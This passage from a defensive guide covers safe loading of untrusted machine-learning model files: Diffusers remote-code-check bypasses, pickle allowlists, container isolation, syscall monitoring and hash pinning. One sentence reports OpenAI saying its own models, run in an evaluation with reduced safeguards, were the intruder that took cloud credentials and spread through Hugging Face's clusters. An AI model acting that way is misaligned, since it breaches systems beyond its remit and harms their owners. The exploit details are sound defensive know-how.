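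Reading the code takes a while. Across all the hubs in the study, 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading. A reader can start with the files that the loader imports first, whose names usually begin with `modeling_`, `configuration_` or `tokenization_`, and then follow their imports.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should avoid all this, but in 2026 researchers found ways around it in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced the problem to two separate decisions. While downloading a repository, Diffusers checked for custom code and refused it without permission. Later, it worked out which code to import and imported it without asking again. An attacker only had to make the two steps disagree:

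- In CVE-2026-44827, the later step turned an unset option into the text "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check didn't look for that name.
- In CVE-2026-44513, the check looked in the wrong place or didn't run. If the custom code came from a second repository, Diffusers searched the first. If the model was already on disk, Diffusers skipped the download step and the check with it.
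- In CVE-2026-45804, the repository changed between the check and the main download.

Loading a model already on disk is the most awkward case, because someone who downloads a model, inspects it and then loads the local copy is taking the right precautions. Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers moved the check to the point where the library imports code, a step all these routes share.

Zaban and Shani's technical account shows that only CVE-2026-45804 depends on a gap between two download requests. The attacks that use the `None.py` file and the second repository work even if nobody changes anything during the download. Pinning the repository to one version therefore stops only one of the flaws, while upgrading Diffusers stops them all. The Hacker News, a security news site, attributed all the flaws to the gap, repeating Zaban and Shani's own summary.

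The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise people who can't upgrade to search a downloaded folder and its subfolders for unexpected `.py` files before loading it. They also advise against using a pipeline from a second repository without reading its code.

### Restricting what a pickle can call

If the weights exist only as a PyTorch file, the file contains a pickle, and the recipient needs a loader that limits which functions it can call:

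```
weights = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own unpickler, which accepts only a short list of classes and functions, mostly those needed to rebuild arrays. Writing the option out is useful even though it is now the default, because a script may run under an older version of PyTorch.

Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 of them (15%) had a model this unpickler would reject. Users can add names to the allowlist but have to decide whether each one is safe. Some libraries instead turn the restriction off. The loading function in flair, a text-processing library, does this because flair's models need names that PyTorch doesn't allow. Someone who calls that function never sees the option, so it is worth searching a library's source code for `weights_only=False` before using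 it on a stranger's file.

The restricted unpickler has had serious flaws too. In CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 loaded files in TorchScript, its format for compiled models, with a different routine that ignored `weights_only`. Keras made much the same mistake with `.h5` files. The harmful part of the file ran only when the user passed data to the model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reproduced the attack only in part, by adding a login key to the user's `authorized_keys` file. PyTorch 2.6 refuses TorchScript files when `weights_only` is on.

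CVE-2026-24747, by contrast, let a crafted file corrupt memory while the unpickler was reading it, which might let an attacker run code without naming any forbidden function. An allowlist of names can't prevent that. Version 2.10 fixes the flaw, so it is the oldest version to use on files from strangers.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. It reads the library's source code and starts from the class of model the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to a list of functions the pickle may call. Otherwise, it adds the class to a list of names the pickle may import, then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes in the same way. It stops when it finds no new classes.

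Keeping separate allowlists for imports and calls greatly reduces what a pickle can call. For sentence-transformers, a library that turns sentences into lists of numbers, a pickle may import 1,087 names but call only 61. The models tested needed five imports and two calls, so even these lists are much wider than necessary.

If a pickle imports a name that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that raises an error only if something uses it. Many models contain leftovers from training that are never used again, and the placeholders let these models load.

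PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the set of 336 and rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted unpickler also blocked all 84 but rejected 95. The figures for each library show where the difference lies:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted unpickler | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
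| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PyTorch's own option loaded every model from twelve of the sixteen libraries, so PickleBall would not have helped there. It helps with the other four, but it rejected most of their YOLO image models, which account for 44 of its 51 rejections. Those models refer to the same class by a long module name in one place and a short one in another, and the short names didn't match the list. In the other seven cases, a model used training information that its author had added later, opened a second pickle when it received data, or needed a class that the library had since dropped.

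PickleBall takes about 14 seconds to make a list for a library and adds less than a millisecond to a typical load. The manual work is a greater burden, since Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the libraries before the tool could analyse them. They also warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do something harmful, though they know of no such attack.

### Loading in isolation

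Sometimes the recipient has to run the sender's code, for example because a model needs a custom architecture or a stored function. The aim is then to make sure that the code finds nothing worth stealing or changing. Here is one way to do this with Docker, a program that runs software in containers:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
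  --memory 16g --pids-limit 512 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/inbox/m1,dst=/model,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/outbox/m1,dst=/out \
  model-loader python /app/load.py /model /out
```

`model-loader` is a container image that the recipient prepares in advance with up-to-date libraries, since the container can't download anything. The model's folder is read-only, and the program can write only to `/out` and to a temporary directory in memory. The container doesn't inherit the user's environment variables, which often hold passwords for online services. Mounting the user's home directory, or the socket that controls Docker, would remove most of this protection.

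| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patched libraries | Published flaws | New flaws, and features that run code by design |
| No network | Remote control, sending files out, downloading more code | Harm inside the container |
| No credentials or personal files | Theft of keys, and logging in to other machines with them | Theft of the model or data that the user puts in the container |
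| Read-only file system | Changes to scripts, login keys and installed libraries | Writes to the output folder |
| Throwaway process | Code that stays in memory and affects the next model | Anything it does before the process ends |
| Limits on memory and processes | Files that exhaust the machine | Slow loading, which needs a time limit |

It is easy to forget to use a throwaway process in a notebook, where the same Python process may stay open for days. Any code that runs in that long-lived process can replace functions in memory, so a malicious model could disable the protection for every model the user loads afterwards. CVE-2025-9906, which let a Keras file turn off safe mode, relied on a setting that persisted in the same way.

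Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed in spring 2026, 14 tried to communicate with another machine or give someone remote control. One of the two they classed as real malware collected the computer's name, the user's name, the contents of `/etc/passwd` and the environment variables, and sent them out over encrypted connections. In the container above, it would have found almost nothing and could not have sent it anywhere. A model from their later scans searched the root user's command history for passwords, but a new container has no such history.

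Zaban and Shani describe how the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 spread. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said the intruder was its own models, running in an evaluation with reduced safeguards. The attack began with a dataset rather than a model file, but the damage came from what the first machine could reach.

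The isolation has to continue after loading, because 19 of the 41 models did their harm only when someone used them, for example by passing them data. Loading those 19 safely in a container and then using them on an ordinary server would have exposed the server to that harm.

A better plan is to copy only data out of the container, never a pickle. If the user needs the weights, the program in the container can save them as a SafeTensors file in `/out`, and the user can load that file elsewhere with a trusted architecture. Malicious code in the container could still write altered weights or a different kind of file, so the user should inspect the output like any other untrusted file.

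A container shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so an attacker who knows a kernel flaw may escape. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier and the better choice for a file that someone has sent unexpectedly. Giving the container a graphics card also exposes the card's driver, and the recipient can usually do a first test without the card. Some harmless models won't work without network access, because their code downloads other files while loading. Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 places in custom code on Hugging Face where a download didn't specify a version, and any that run during loading would fail. Blocking these downloads is inconvenient, but it also keeps out files that nobody has inspected.

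### Watching what a model does

Monitoring records the system calls a program makes, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or connect to another computer. The difficulty is telling which calls come from the model. One call to `torch.load` can cause thousands of them, and the library makes most of those for its own purposes. ModelShield, the tool by Ali and Case, deals with this by attaching a label to each call:

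1. It replaces each library's loading and prediction functions with wrappers. The wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase, loading or execution, into a table, next to the number of the thread that is running.
2. The wrapper then calls the original function. Whenever that thread makes a system call, a small program inside the Linux kernel looks up the thread in the table and adds the label to its record of the call.
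3. When the thread starts another thread or process, the kernel program copies the label to it, so a command shell started by the model carries the model's label.
4. ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of attack, each an ordered series of steps.

One pattern describes the theft of a login key. The program opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address, and sends data over that connection. The amount sent must roughly match the amount read, allowing for encoding. A model that reads a system file and separately downloads its weights doesn't fit the pattern, because the sizes and connections don't correspond.

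On the set of 336 files, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models and found 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Ali and Case examined the 37 misses:

| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing text | 23 |
| The file needed a package that wasn't installed | 5 |
| The file attacked only Windows | 4 |
| The file failed before doing anything | 4 |
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

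When they installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught all five. They point out that ModelShield recognised every attack that actually ran. That is a fair defence of its detection patterns, but the user gets no warning either way. A malicious file that does nothing in a test container may still carry out its attack on the user's computer, where the package it needs is installed. The test environment should therefore have the same packages as the real one.

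ModelShield found five of the eight malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed in their sample of 10,000. Two of the others crashed the library before their attack could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing else, and ModelShield's patterns exclude a lone read to avoid false alarms.

The median scan took 12.3 seconds, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. PickleScan's median was 0.07 seconds. Ali and Case excluded files above 5 GB, so scanning large language models may take much longer.

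Ali and Case say that ModelShield was the only tool they evaluated with no false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* introduces another dynamic system, RE-MOAT, which has since matched that result on nearly the same files. RE-MOAT takes the opposite approach, listing between 4 and 21 permitted actions for each library and phase and reporting anything else. Its developers built the lists by running 600 models they had made and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new action by hand.

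| | ModelShield | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Actions that match a known pattern of attack | Actions that aren't on a list |
| Libraries | 17 | PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow |
| Harmless models flagged | 0 of 252 | 0 of 254 |
| Malicious models missed | 37 of 84 | 21 of 80 |

RE-MOAT's developers count its misses as zero because they reclassified those 21 files as harmless. Eighteen only printed a message or did something similar, and the other three failed or never ran their code. The developers had also left out three Windows files, moved the mislabeled file to the harmless group, and installed every package the models needed, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. One difference does seem to come from the method, since ModelShield ignored four files that wrote to harmless places, such as a text file in the current folder, while RE-MOAT treated every unexpected write as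 suspicious.

RE-MOAT also detected all 31 attacks in another test, without any rule written for a particular flaw. Most of the attacks were based on eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, and the test used old versions of the libraries or turned their protections off. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That run covered only loading, and nobody checked the models RE-MOAT passed, so it is evidence of few false alarms but doesn't measure how many attacks were missed.

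The lists have an advantage over patterns inside a container without a network. A model's attempt to connect to another machine breaks RE-MOAT's rules even though it fails, but a ModelShield pattern that ends with sending data may never complete.

Neither system will detect code that waits for a certain date or input. RE-MOAT also has no defence against code that detects monitoring, though its developers know of no models that do this. It currently records violations without stopping them, so the model still has to run in isolation. Isolation is much more useful than monitoring for someone loading one model, but monitoring makes sense for an organisation that takes in hundreds.

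### Loading the same bytes that were inspected

All this work is wasted if the file changes between inspection and loading. CVE-2026-45804 in Diffusers shows how this can happen within a single function call. Diffusers first downloaded a repository's settings file and checked it for custom code. It then downloaded the whole repository in a separate request. If the user hadn't specified a version, each request fetched whatever was newest at that moment:

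```
request 1    settings file       version A    no custom code, so the check passes
             the author updates the repository
request 2    whole repository    version B    settings now refer to a code file
import       Diffusers runs the code from version B
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives the gap between the requests as about half a second, while Zaban and Shani measured 0.3 seconds. An attacker couldn't target one person's download but could repeatedly change a popular repository and change it back. A repository with 10,000 downloads a day is downloaded about every nine seconds, so with a 0.3-second gap, roughly one change in thirty would affect a download. People who already had the files in their local cache were safe because Diffusers didn't download them again.

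Diffusers 0.38.0, which fixed this flaw, came out on 30 April 2026. Zaban and Shani date the public record to 20 May, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) dates it to 15 July.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers. After a user reads a repository's code and passes `trust_remote_code=True`, some of the library's loading functions fetch the code file again and may get a newer version than the one the user read. Transformers prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and Zaban and Shani don't mention a fix.

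Specifying a commit closes both gaps. Every version of a Hugging Face repository has a commit hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents and history:

```
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

folder = snapshot_download(
    "author/model",
    revision="<the full 40-character commit hash>",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json"],
)
```

Neither a branch name such as `main` nor a tag fixes the version, because a branch name refers to the newest commit and the author can move a tag. The last argument limits the download to weights and settings, which excludes pickles and Python files. Some models need a vocabulary file in another format, which the user can add to the list. If a model's code is in a different repository from its weights, the separate `code_revision` option in Transformers sets the version of the code.

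A file that arrives by email has no commit hash, and even a downloaded file can change on disk. Siddiq and colleagues include in their threat model an attacker who replaces a model in the local cache while the original on the hub stays clean. The inspector should therefore calculate a SHA-256 hash of every file it reads and put the hashes in its report:

```
import hashlib

def sha256(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
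        return hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
```

Just before loading the model, the loading script recalculates the hashes and stops if any differ from those in the report or if the folder contains a file the report doesn't list. Changing even one byte of a file changes its hash. The model's folder is read-only in the container, so nothing running there can change a file after the comparison. A hash that the sender publishes is less useful because it shows only that the file arrived as the sender intended.

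### Three files

Suppose a recipient has three models to deal with, all of which have been through the inspection described earlier.

The first case is a set of SafeTensors weights from a Hugging Face repository, with a `config.json` beside them. If `config.json` names a standard architecture that Transformers includes, the recipient downloads the weights and settings at a fixed commit, leaves `trust_remote_code` off, passes `use_safetensors=True` and loads the model on an ordinary computer. Isolation would add little, as long as the chat template contains nothing odd. If the settings refer to a Python file in the repository, the recipient has to read that file and whatever it imports. Someone who can't do that should choose a model with a standard architecture, or treat the code as untrusted and always run the model in a container.

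The second is a `.keras` file with a Lambda layer. An up-to-date Keras with safe mode on will refuse it, and the error message will suggest turning safe mode off. The recipient should instead decode the stored function without running it. Suppose it only divides by 255. Then the simplest solution is to write the architecture in Python with a `Rescaling` layer in place of the Lambda layer, and load only the weights from the file:

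```
model = build_model()
model.load_weights("model.keras")
```

Because `build_model` is the recipient's own function, the sender's function never runs, and the new model can work outside the container. If the architecture is too complicated to rewrite, the recipient can ask the author for a version without the Lambda layer. Turning safe mode off is a last resort, only inside the container and only for a function the recipient has read and understood. If nobody can explain the function, the recipient shouldn't load the file.

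The third is an `.h5` file from 2019 whose author no longer answers messages. If the inspection found no `model_config` attribute, the recipient writes the architecture and loads the weights with a current version of Keras.

If the attribute is there and every layer in it is an ordinary Keras layer, the recipient can load the whole model in the container with Keras 3.15.0 and safe mode on. They then save the weights as a SafeTensors file and keep that instead of the original, so the next person doesn't have to repeat this work.

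An old `.h5` file with a Lambda layer is difficult to load safely. Its bytecode may run only under the version of Python that created it, and Keras 2 ignores safe mode for this format. No patched combination of versions is available, so loading the model means running an unknown program with outdated libraries. The recipient should rewrite the function from its disassembly, as with the `.keras` file. If that fails and the model is still worth loading, they can load it in a virtual machine with no network, save the weights, inspect them and delete the machine.
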